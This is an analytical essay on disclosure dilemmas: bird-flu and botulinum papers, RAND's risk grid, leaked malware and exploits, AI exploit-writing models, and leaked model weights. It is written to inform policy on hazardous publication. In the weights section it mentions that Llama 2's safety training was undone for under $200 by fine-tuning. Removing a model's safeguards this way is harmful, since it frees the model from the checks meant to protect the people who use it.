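The US government had no good way to require redaction. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive left two options for basic research, open publication or classification. Officials couldn't practically classify work done in unclassified laboratories. Only export controls could impose redaction, and the Dutch government tried to use them on Fouchier's paper.

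At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of the papers. It thought the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research, and it had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help scientists watch for dangerous strains in nature. Both journals published the mutations that year. In Imperiale's summary, the journals, the scientists and the National Institutes of Health did not heed the board's first recommendation.

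Redaction could still have been useful, even though many scientists already knew about the work. The scientists in Malta, the journals' reviewers and the board's members were mostly experts. Opponents of publication were more worried about people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could build a virus from a published genetic sequence but could not have discovered the sequence themselves. Most of these people had presumably not seen the manuscripts, so redaction would have kept the details from them for as long as the experts kept quiet.

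Redaction would have done less to stop a first-rate laboratory. All of the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though no single strain had them all, and Kawaoka had reached a similar result by another method at about the same time. A skilled team could probably have worked out the missing details within a few years, so redaction would mainly have delayed its work.

The length of the delay also depends on how many people are allowed to see the full version. Suppose 100 people have the missing details, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them. The details have a 90% chance of staying secret for one year and a 37% chance for ten. With 1,000 people, the chance of their staying secret for even one year is 37%. These numbers are invented, but sharing details privately probably works much better with a short list of recipients.

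This was a serious problem for bird flu, because laboratories in many countries watch for changes in the virus and would have wanted to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest thinking of nature as one of the "bad actors." Publishing the mutations helps people who want to start a pandemic, but withholding them makes a natural pandemic harder to anticipate. A list of recipients long enough to protect against the natural threat might have been too long to keep the details from human attackers.

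So redaction would mainly have given governments more time. That time would have been valuable if they had used it to improve vaccines or surveillance, but of little use otherwise.

The dispute also drew attention to the research, as public disputes over a release tend to do. Lewis and colleagues add that such disputes show bad actors which methods experts consider especially dangerous, and may reward scientists who want notoriety or citations. The board isn't solely to blame for the publicity, since Fouchier had already told a conference how dangerous his virus was. But it got involved only after the scientists had finished the experiments and submitted the papers. Lewis and colleagues would rather have institutions assess such work before it starts. If an institution changes its plans at that stage, there is no manuscript to dispute and probably no press coverage.

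*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* says that since then, editors faced with similar papers have almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety precautions. Imperiale reports that the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to give risky papers an extra review. These reviews have led to requests for changes but no rejections over biosafety or biosecurity concerns.

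### Botulinum toxin H

In the third case, the dangerous detail was not circulating. The discoverers of a botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence in 2013, and the journal agreed to leave it out because no known antitoxin worked against the toxin. Anyone who wanted the sequence would have had to get it from the researchers or obtain the bacterium and work it out.

Withholding the sequence probably did not stop many attackers. Lewis and colleagues think the worst realistic outcome was a new terrorist weapon, not a global catastrophe, and that a terrorist group would have needed considerable sophistication to make one from the sequence. Secrecy also kept the sequence from scientists who could have looked for a treatment, and they probably outnumbered the capable terrorists.

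Other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium and found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The case is therefore good evidence against excessive caution.

This case is weaker evidence for publishing everything. Sharing samples with other laboratories corrected the mistake, and the researchers could have done that sooner without publishing the sequence. A few laboratories would have been enough to test the existing antitoxins, so the list of recipients could have been much shorter than the one for bird flu. If each of ten recipients had the same invented 0.1% chance of leaking the sequence within a year, the chance of it staying secret that long would have been 99%.

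In a commentary on the later tests, which Lewis and colleagues quote, Paul Keim wrote that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Scientists who withhold a sequence face no competition in studying it, even if their motives are good, so it would be better for someone else to decide who gets access. The journal could also have set a date for reviewing the decision, or made publication conditional on prompt testing elsewhere. It had justified secrecy by saying there was no antitoxin, so the first step was to check whether that was true.

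### How RAND scores a release

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, propose a two-part assessment with 26 questions, meant to make decisions like these routine. Their working paper, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, has not been peer reviewed. They designed the assessment for their own centre, which studies biological threats, and say that other institutions could adapt it.

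When researchers propose a project, they answer the ten questions in Part I, which should take less than half an hour. They describe any dangerous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, how much harm the misuse could do and what good the information might do. If the project goes ahead, they answer the sixteen questions in Part II within eight weeks of its start, and no later than halfway through. They repeat both parts at the end, before publishing. This gives managers several chances to act before there is a finished paper.

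Researchers use answers from Part II to give scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of harm and for its consequences, and average each set. They convert the averages into two final scores and look these up in a five-by-five grid to find which of four risk groups the project belongs to.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish it without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
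| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences is in the intermediate group. Managers weigh the project's benefits as well as its position on the grid, and can ask a board of experts for advice.

The two middle groups correspond to options that American officials lacked in 2012. An institute can impose these options on its own staff without waiting for national policy to change, but it has less control over what happens next. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even if only people who need it are supposed to see it.

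RAND leaves the decision to managers, so no reviewer has a veto, but the institute has the final say on its own work and may want to publish. James Diggans described the alternative in a National Academies publication, drawing on a report by the companies Twist Bioscience and Microsoft. The report's reviewers disagreed widely about what was dangerous, and he observed that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence if authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. This is roughly the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since any one person can block a detail instead of releasing it.

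The framework does not exempt information that is already available. Its first question covers projects that might amplify existing hazards as well as those that might discover new ones. A researcher who planned to gather scattered methods into one convenient guide could not truthfully answer "no" just because each method was already in print. Part II covers in more detail how novel and accessible the information is.

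Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme shows why such an assessment should include published information. Atanda and colleagues recount that the group's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, began it after reading Western biomedical books and journals. His group drew on peer-reviewed articles, set up a crude laboratory and started growing bacteria, but never carried out the large attack it had planned. Anyone with access to a good library could have read the articles, and most readers had done no harm with them. They became more dangerous when someone searched them for help making a weapon. The programme's failure suggests that the articles were far from sufficient, so the case is stronger evidence that terrorists read scientific journals than that journals can make them capable of mass murder.

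RAND's grid is less suitable for deciding whether to republish something. If an editor scores the overall likelihood that somebody will misuse a well-known method, the score may be high even if one more article would make no difference. The editor should instead score how much the article would increase that likelihood, but this will usually fall in the lowest category. Atanda and colleagues admit that the grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same category, although the second means a hundred times the expected harm. They recommend calculating expected harm more directly when an outcome is unlikely but very bad. Editors considering whether to reprint dangerous biology nearly always face such outcomes.

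## Leaked attack code: Mirai, EternalBlue and Babuk

Leaked attack code, unlike a paper on bird flu, can help people with very little skill, because they can often just run it. It also leaves more evidence than most leaks, because defenders can collect copies of a malicious program and see who reuses it. Three releases between 2016 and 2021 show what attackers did with leaked code more clearly than the CIA hacking files do.

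### Mirai

Mirai takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras, video recorders and home routers, originally by trying common and factory-set passwords. The hijacked devices form a botnet, and whoever controls it can order them all to flood one target with traffic until it stops working. Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. On 30 September its author posted the source code online. He chose to release his own code, so this was not strictly a leak, but people who copied it afterwards faced the same choice as people who copy leaked code.

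In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed the program for seven months. They watched traffic reaching 4.7 million internet addresses and set up fake devices for attackers to infect. In the two months before the code's release, 24 distinct versions of Mirai appeared on a malware-scanning service. By the end of February 2017, the researchers had collected more than a thousand and had traced 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. They recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets.

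The best-known attack came three weeks after the release. It hit Dyn, a company that directs internet users to websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. It came from a different botnet than the original, which had attacked the journalist Brian Krebs's site in September. The Dyn attackers seem to have needed little beyond what the author had posted. Their program showed no sign of developing over time, yet their botnet became the largest by one measure. Another group kept adding passwords, but its botnet ranked only 19th out of 33.

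The release increased the number of botnets much more than the number of infected devices. Mirai had already infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September. The total reached 600,000 in late November, after some variants began exploiting a flaw in home routers, but fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. One reason is probably that Mirai removes rival programs from any device it infects, so the new botnets were partly competing for the same cameras. They also attacked each other's control servers.

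These figures do not show how many attacks the release caused. The researchers began recording attack orders only three days before the release, so they had almost no earlier data to compare the 15,194 attacks with. The variants did not necessarily come from different attackers either. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Fortinet traced four named variants to a single author.

The overall pattern still resembles the one *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes for attacks on websites. Skilled hackers keep a technique to themselves while there are plenty of targets, then sell it or publish it to improve their reputation. Unskilled attackers then use it in a second wave against the remaining sites.

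People have kept copies of Mirai's code online, saying they are for research. The code has been useful to researchers. Antonakakis and colleagues relied on it to design their measurements, and recognised new samples by matching distinctive text from it. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) shows how to classify the descendants by the settings and password lists inside them. But researchers could do some of this work without the release. Akamai, a company that protects websites, had already studied captured samples to work out how infected devices communicated with their controllers.

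Criminals found the code useful too. Avast, a security company, described inexperienced hackers who made minor changes to Mirai, built botnets and sometimes rented them out. In 2018 an anonymous Twitter user published the code of seven variants, and Avast found that they differed little from the original. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) counted 13,281 pieces of malware for connected devices in 2016 and 80,853 in 2018, though Mirai never made up more than about half of any year's total.

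By then, another copy on an obscure site probably added very little, but a well-explained copy on a popular site could still have reached beginners. Most defenders don't need the full program. A security company could keep much of the benefit of publishing by releasing only the pieces of text that identify Mirai and giving the rest to researchers who ask for it.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit, a program that uses a particular flaw to break into a computer. It attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Security researchers attribute it to the US National Security Agency, which had kept it secret. Microsoft released a patch a month before the exploit leaked.

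| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft patches the supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers worldwide, including many in British hospitals, and displayed a ransom demand. NotPetya looked similar but mainly destroyed data, first in Ukraine and then at large companies elsewhere. The British and American governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

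If they were right, the leak helped states that already employed skilled hackers. Those states apparently could not build the same tools themselves, or had not bothered to, whereas people who say that serious attackers must already have a tool tend to assume that all such attackers can build the same things. The patch had also given everyone a clue, since a skilled person can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed. Yet no comparable outbreak occurred in the month between the patch and the leak, and WannaCry came four weeks after the leak.

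The leak did not cause all of the damage. NotPetya first spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and could also use stolen passwords to infect computers that had the patch. WannaCry relied much more on missing patches. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP, which some organisations still used, and released a public patch for it only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

Within days of WannaCry, security researchers had rewritten EternalBlue for a free program that companies use to test their own defences. The new version let staff show a reluctant manager that an attacker could get in. It also saved attackers the work of figuring out the leaked original. A tool that only checks whether the patch is missing would have given defenders most of the benefit with much less risk.

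In June, researchers at RiskSense reported that they had adapted EternalBlue to a version of Windows 10 that the leaked version did not attack. They left out details that they thought would help only attackers. They also warned that many defenders were watching for a separate tool, leaked alongside EternalBlue, that attackers did not need. This warning was worth publishing because defenders needed it and could act on it without having the code.

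### Babuk

Babuk was a criminal group whose ransomware locked victims' files until they paid. The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators* reports that the group's builder, a tool for making ready-to-use copies of the ransomware, leaked in June 2021. That September, one of the group's developers leaked the source code, which others could modify.

SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identifies ten ransomware families that drew on the leaked Babuk code. All ten attacked ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine, so one attack can stop many servers. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targeting ESXi Devices* links one descendant of the code to several real attacks.

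Until early 2022, there was little sign that anyone was reusing the leaked Babuk code. The variants that SentinelOne studied emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Someone deciding in early 2022 whether to host another copy could have seen months without much harm and wrongly expected that to continue.

SentinelOne concluded that the leak helped groups that lacked the expertise to attack such systems. One of them may have been Conti, a large gang with middle managers and a human resources department. Conti's leaked messages from early 2021 show that it had trouble getting its ESXi program to work. A version of the program appeared in April 2022, and an apparent forerunner closely resembled Babuk. A highly capable organisation can still lack expertise in one area, so a publisher can't assume that well-resourced criminals gain nothing from a leak.

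Shared code is not always copied from a leak. SentinelOne also found similarities between Babuk and a program linked to the REvil gang, but reports of REvil's ESXi ransomware go back to June 2021, three months before Babuk's source code leaked. The gangs may have hired the same developer, or there may have been smaller, private leaks. Four other major groups had ESXi programs with no obvious similarity to Babuk, which suggests that some of the ten families would have obtained ESXi ransomware without the leak.

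Publicity may have contributed as much as availability to the increase in Babuk-like variants. In February 2023 a campaign called ESXiArgs briefly devastated some unpatched cloud services. Some reports linked it to Babuk's code, but SentinelOne found little resemblance. Delamotte, who wrote the SentinelOne report, told SC Magazine that the campaign had probably shown a wider audience what such attacks were worth, and that this drove the increase. If so, the attention hazard was considerable even though the code had been public for more than a year.

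The leak also helped victims by allowing researchers to release a free tool for unlocking files about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. Only the researchers needed a copy of the leaked material for this. The tool presumably did little for victims of the later variants, whose operators could create new keys.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

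Case studies like these show that attackers reuse leaked code, but not how many attacks would have happened without the leaks. To study the related question of how disclosure affects attacks, researchers have compared attacks on many flaws before and after the flaws became public.

The best-known result dates from 2012, when Bilge and Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. According to the summary in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), the secret attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, and the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure. Secret attacks are usually few, so that increase probably started from a small number. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers had already found.

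*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites two other older studies with similar findings. Arora and colleagues found in 2006 that disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch both made attacks more frequent in the short run. Mitra and Ransbotham found in 2015 that these events made attacks happen sooner.

Such results may not be due to publication alone. Researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws in important software, the same software attackers want to target. Security companies also learn from disclosure what to look for, so they may start to notice attacks that were already happening. A patch often comes out on the same day as the description of the flaw, which makes it hard to tell which of the two the attackers used.

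Attack dates are also unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. In the first version of their data, 40% of the supposed attack dates were actually dates when someone published an exploit. An analyst who missed this error might conclude that publishing code causes attacks instantly.

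Even the time it takes for exploit code to appear depends heavily on the sample:

- Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 flaws and found public exploit code for 3,164, about 4%. The median delay was two days but the mean was 91, because some exploits came very late.
- *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) gives a median of 12 days after disclosure for serious flaws that attackers are known to have used and that had public exploit code by September 2025.
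- Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median is 610 days, among exploited flaws whose first recorded exploit code came after disclosure.

A website that cites any of these numbers to show that attackers will soon have an exploit anyway should therefore explain which flaws the number covers.

Exploit code can also help to detect attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* describes a system that turns public exploits into rules for spotting attacks in a computer's logs. For 33 of the flaws tested, an exploit was public a median of 22 days before anyone published such a rule. Defenders could have used that time to write one, but attackers also had the code.

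### Exploits written by AI

AI is making older figures on exploit development time less useful. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites an earlier RAND study in which developers took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit, and notes that AI may soon change this. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, can read a program's code, find a flaw and return a working exploit with little human help. If attackers get models like it, a leaked exploit will help them less, since they could write their own from a description of the flaw or a patch, but those descriptions and patches would become more dangerous.

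Mosk's data cover flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, which he followed until October 2026. The largest group contains 84,790 flaws from thousands of software makers, and attackers are known to have exploited about 1.5% of them. They had used 41% of those exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, and the first public evidence of an attack came a median of 17 days after publication. Nearly 5% of the group had public exploit code, so many exploits never lead to a recorded attack.

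A more direct test came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of large American firms to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which could not use it, and found that access more than doubled the number of flaws a firm disclosed. The number of flaws exploited did not change, and the share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from about 1.4%. If attackers simply used whatever became public, attacks should have increased along with disclosures.

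The extra disclosures therefore seem to have done little harm in their first months. This is partly because the firms were finding flaws that attackers had not found, they fixed them as fast as before, and the attackers lacked Mythos. Mosk cannot see whether users installed the fixes, and attacks on Chinese products usually come to light much later, which makes a one-month comparison less reliable. He got a similar result over three months using large firms outside China. The finding applies to flaws that a company discloses with a fix ready, and much less to working code that leaks without one.

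### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In early March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for flaws in Exchange, its email server software. A Chinese state-linked group had been exploiting the flaws since January. Within weeks at least ten skilled groups had used them, according to an Ars Technica article copied to the WLUG mailing list, *Critics fume after Github removes exploit code for Exchange vulnerabilities*. Vice reports that more hackers joined in after Microsoft announced the flaws.

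The researcher Nguyen Jang then posted an exploit on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, and GitHub removed it. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that exploit code has educational value, but that this code was for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively using (*GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*).

Nguyen said that publishing the exploit would prompt organisations to patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, agreed that exploit code can be an incentive to patch, but other analysts replied that small organisations often can't do so quickly. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should keep the code private and publish advice on defence.

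Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal kept defenders from analysing the exploit while attacks continued. According to devtake, Dave Kennedy, another security specialist, complained that Microsoft-owned GitHub had removed code aimed at a Microsoft product for which a patch was already available. Marcus Hutchins, who had helped stop WannaCry, defended the removal because more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched, according to Creative Collaboration (2021), which reposted the same Ars Technica article. Ars Technica noted that copies were still available but declined to link to them.

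Researchers often try to publish less than a full exploit, and Malwarebytes (2021) says that most leave out specific components. But it also describes an Exchange exploit, apparently broken on purpose, that needed only a slight change to work. Repairing such a program probably takes some skill, so the omission may still stop complete beginners. The redaction is weak, however, if the repair is easy enough that others post the working version.

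In April 2021, GitHub proposed new rules on exploits and malware. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) distinguished "actively harmful content" from code that is merely stored in support of research. SecurityWeek reported that security researchers disliked the draft. GitHub later admitted that its broad language could seem hostile to them.

GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version of the policy in June. The policy explicitly allows material that both attackers and defenders can use. It bans using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or lost data, and lets users appeal.

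Under its current policy, GitHub may restrict a particular copy of attack code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using the site to deliver the code. It usually requires people to log in to access the copy, and removes it only as a last resort. GitHub says the restrictions are temporary where feasible and are not meant to purge other copies.

These rules would probably not have justified the removal in March 2021. Attackers were exploiting the flaw on a large scale, but GitHub did not say in its statement that they were using its site to deliver the code. The policy is designed to interrupt attacks under way, which a website can do quite well, but not to keep knowledge from people who might attack later. That seems reasonable for code that already has many copies, but it gives little protection when GitHub's copy is the first that beginners can easily find.

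### What a patch changes

The Exchange dispute was largely about whether the exploit would persuade enough people to patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 servers are still unpatched and attackers will break into 10% of them in the next month. Publishing an exploit raises that share to 12%. Publication causes no extra break-ins if it also leads the owners of about 8,300 servers, a sixth of the total, to patch before anyone attacks them.

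If attackers would have broken into 50% of the servers anyway, and the exploit raises this to 52%, then getting about 1,900 more servers patched, or 4%, is enough to offset the harm. So publishing is easier to justify when attackers are already succeeding without it. But in March 2021 the attacks were already in the headlines. Owners who had ignored that news, or had nobody to install the patch, were unlikely to act because of a file on GitHub.

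Without a patch, owners can do much less. They may be able to switch off the affected system or block some of its functions, but many can't do so for long. The Record's *Researcher publishes GitHub token-stealing exploit, blames Microsoft’s disclosure process* describes how a researcher published a working exploit for a flaw in Microsoft's code editor in 2026. He bypassed the company's reporting process because he was unhappy with how it had treated his earlier reports. His complaint may have been fair, but users could not fix Microsoft's process, and publishing without warning gave the company no time to protect them.

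Even a patch can expose a flaw before it protects anyone. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) examined Firefox, a browser whose developers work on fixes in public before sending them to users. An attacker who searched the public code for security fixes could have made the total time users were exposed more than nine times as long for one version and ten times as long for another. These figures are old and cover only one product, but an AI model that reads code well would make such a search easier.

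As more people install a patch, copies of the exploit become less dangerous, so waiting a few months can remove much of the harm of republication. Waiting does not work for everything that leaks. Nobody can patch the released weights of an AI model, and many of the devices that Mirai infected had no good way to receive updates. Deutsche Telekom fixed its customers' routers soon after the attack in November 2016 because it could update them automatically. But a camera with its factory password remains exposed until its owner changes the password or replaces the camera, and most owners never learn that there is a problem.

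## Leaked model weights: LLaMA and after

People can use leaked model weights, like leaked attack code, without understanding how they work, but they need hardware, and what they can do depends on the model's capabilities. A stolen copy of a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and writes exploits for them, could be very dangerous. The best-known leaks so far have involved much weaker models. In two of the three cases below, the developer later gave away the same model or a better one.

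### How LLaMA got out

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and Meta considered applications case by case. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests.

On 3 March somebody posted a download link on an anonymous message board. The files spread over a peer-to-peer network, in which people who download a file also pass it on, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's download instructions, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. The Verge spoke to several researchers who had tried the leaked files and thought they were genuine. One had compared the files with Meta's official copy and found they matched.

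Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it would keep sharing the models with researchers. It also sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, removed some of this material, but nobody could remove the copies on people's own computers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites LLaMA as an example of how hard it is to enforce restrictions on who may use a model.

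Meta's plan depended on many recipients all keeping the files to themselves, and the files leaked after a week. In the invented example about bird flu, a thousand recipients had a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year.

### What people did with it

Within two weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smaller models on ordinary laptops with software by the programmer Georgi Gerganov. A Stanford group spent less than $600 training the 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, and called the result Alpaca. The group soon took its public demonstration offline, citing the cost and the weakness of its content filters, but left the code and training data online. Stanford was the kind of applicant Meta approved, so Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak. But people who wanted to reproduce it at home needed LLaMA's weights, and the leak was the easiest way to get them.

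The makers of Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, tried a kind of redaction by publishing only the differences between their weights and Meta's, which were useless without the originals. This respected Meta's licence but did little to limit who could use Vicuna, because the originals were already circulating.

In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that Meta had released LLaMA with few protections and should have expected it to spread, and they warned of fraud, spam, malware and harassment. For example, they said LLaMA would write a note in which someone pretended to be a person's son and asked for money, whereas ChatGPT refused. This shows that LLaMA had weaker safeguards. But most people can write such a note themselves, so the danger was that criminals could produce thousands of convincing ones cheaply,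 and the example doesn't show that anyone had done so.

Meta did not become more restrictive. On 18 July it released Llama 2 for the public to download, and allowed most commercial uses.

There is little documented misuse of LLaMA. In June 2023 the Washington Post reported that people were using it to build sexually explicit chatbots. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, but by then Meta was openly offering a model of that size, so they may not have needed the leak. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president by NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications, mentions that Llama 2, which Meta had released deliberately, may have helped attackers steal employees' login details.

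This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Mirai. Researchers could count Mirai's attacks because the hijacked devices sent traffic across the internet, but a developer can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. People also can't tell from a scammer's email which model wrote it, if any did. So LLaMA may have caused more harm than anyone has recorded, though probably not a disaster, since that would have been hard to miss.

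Since Llama 2 was at least as capable as LLaMA, the leak mostly gave people without permission a head start of four and a half months. Someone deciding whether to host a copy in March 2023 could not have known this. The enthusiasm for LLaMA may have encouraged Meta to release the next model openly, in which case the leak's effect went beyond the head start.

### Mistral and Llama 3.1

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed language model to a public hosting site without saying where it came from. People who tried it noticed that it resembled the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and did unusually well on some tests. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model, which Mistral had built by further training Llama 2.

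Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand that the site remove the files. Mistral had less reason to worry about its leak than Meta's critics thought Meta had about LLaMA, because Mistral was already giving away some of its other models. NTIA notes that Mistral had released one of them, Mixtral 8x7B, through a peer-to-peer network designed to evade control by any one party. The leak may have cost Mistral some sales, and it embarrassed the customer, but it seems unlikely to have put anyone in much danger.

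Mensch's statement authenticated the files, which gave users more reason to spend time on them. Some converted the compressed weights into a format easier to modify and built new versions. If the model had been dangerous, this would have been a good reason for the company to say less.

The leak of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 had even less effect. The model was Meta's largest at the time, with 405 billion parameters. A copy of about 820 gigabytes reportedly appeared online a day before the planned release, and Meta released the model on schedule. People who hosted the leaked copy were like the website that publishes on Monday because a rival will publish on Tuesday, except that the later publisher, Meta, owned the model.

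Leaking weights a day early does little harm if the release goes ahead, but it could do a lot of harm if the developer finds a serious problem on the last day, because it can no longer cancel the release. Leakers can't know that this won't happen.

### What another host adds

A copy on a peer-to-peer network stays available only as long as somebody keeps sharing it, and downloading a very large file from a few home computers can take days. A commercial host is faster and more reliable, and usually has a search box and instructions. It can also make the leak more permanent, because everyone who downloads the files can share them after the host removes them.

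Compression probably matters more. Weights usually take up 16 bits per parameter when a developer releases them. Rounding each number to about 4 bits, which engineers call quantisation, makes the model somewhat worse but much smaller. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits for each gives these approximate sizes:

| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
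| LLaMA, 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB |

The compressed 7-billion-parameter model fits in the memory of a cheap laptop, but the largest model needs expensive equipment even after compression, so most people can't run it. Hosting only the full-size files of a huge model therefore does little to help amateurs, but compressing them to fit a desktop computer may help a great deal, even though the weights had already leaked.

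Modified versions can add even more. NTIA says people with the weights can strip out a model's safety features by training it further, which takes far less skill and money than building a model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Llama 2's chat models for less than $200 each. One person can do this and share the result, so others don't need to spend the $200. Rehosting the modified version is an example of what Schneier calls technique propagation.

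The savings on building the model itself are much larger. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Few scammers would spend that much, so a leak gives them a model they would not soon have built themselves. They could, however, use another free model, so the comparison with existing models matters a great deal.

### Marginal risk

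People who defend the release of model weights often say that a model adds nothing dangerous to what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues call the added danger *marginal risk*, and set out six steps for estimating it. They wrote about models that developers release openly, but the steps also work for leaked ones:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how they would do it and what resources they have.
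2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before they had language models to write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes things worse, given those risks and defences. The comparison can be with a web search, or with a closed model that people use through the developer's website.
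5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two threats. For software that automatically finds security flaws, they judged the marginal risk in early 2024 to be low. Attackers had used such tools for years, there was no evidence that any had successfully used open models for this purpose, and defenders could use the models too.

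They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed before open image models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let people without technical skills make pictures of a specific person, and some run on a phone.

The judgement about security flaws is now out of date, since models have become much better at finding them. It also relied on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected firms first to try to preserve that advantage. If Mythos's weights had leaked that month, the assumption would have failed immediately, so the low estimate for ordinary open models would hardly apply to such a leak.

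NTIA uses a stricter definition. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater for models with widely available weights than for similar models without them.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from models whose weights are already widely available.

NTIA concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it would never need to. It recommended that the government gather evidence and be ready to act.

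The third condition is hard to apply to leaked models. If officials treat a leaked model as already widely available, the leak makes the next release of a similar model look safer, so a thief could change what a careful government allows. Leaving leaked models out of the comparison would also be wrong, because criminals can use them. It seems best to include a leaked model only to the extent that people have it and can run it, which is what counterfactual possession measures. A file that five people downloaded and nobody could run should hardly affect the next decision.

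Another objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% of its previous value. No single release would look important, but after fifteen releases the chance would have more than doubled. This is a problem for any method that compares each model only with the last one. NTIA seems aware of it, and warns that marginal analysis does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model "as long as other equally unsafe systems already exist."

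That warning is good advice for a government, which can act on several models at once. It applies less to a person deciding whether to rehost one leaked model, who can't do anything about the others. If an equally dangerous model is free and just as easy to use, hosting the leaked one does little further harm. The person should still check that the two models are equally good at the dangerous task, because similar scores on general tests don't show this.

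The burden of proof also matters. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. They say the studies alone do not demonstrate a marginal risk, not that the studies are wrong. Someone who wants to publish can easily turn "nobody has demonstrated a risk" into "there is no risk." NTIA points out that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence needed to stop a release may arrive only after the model is released.

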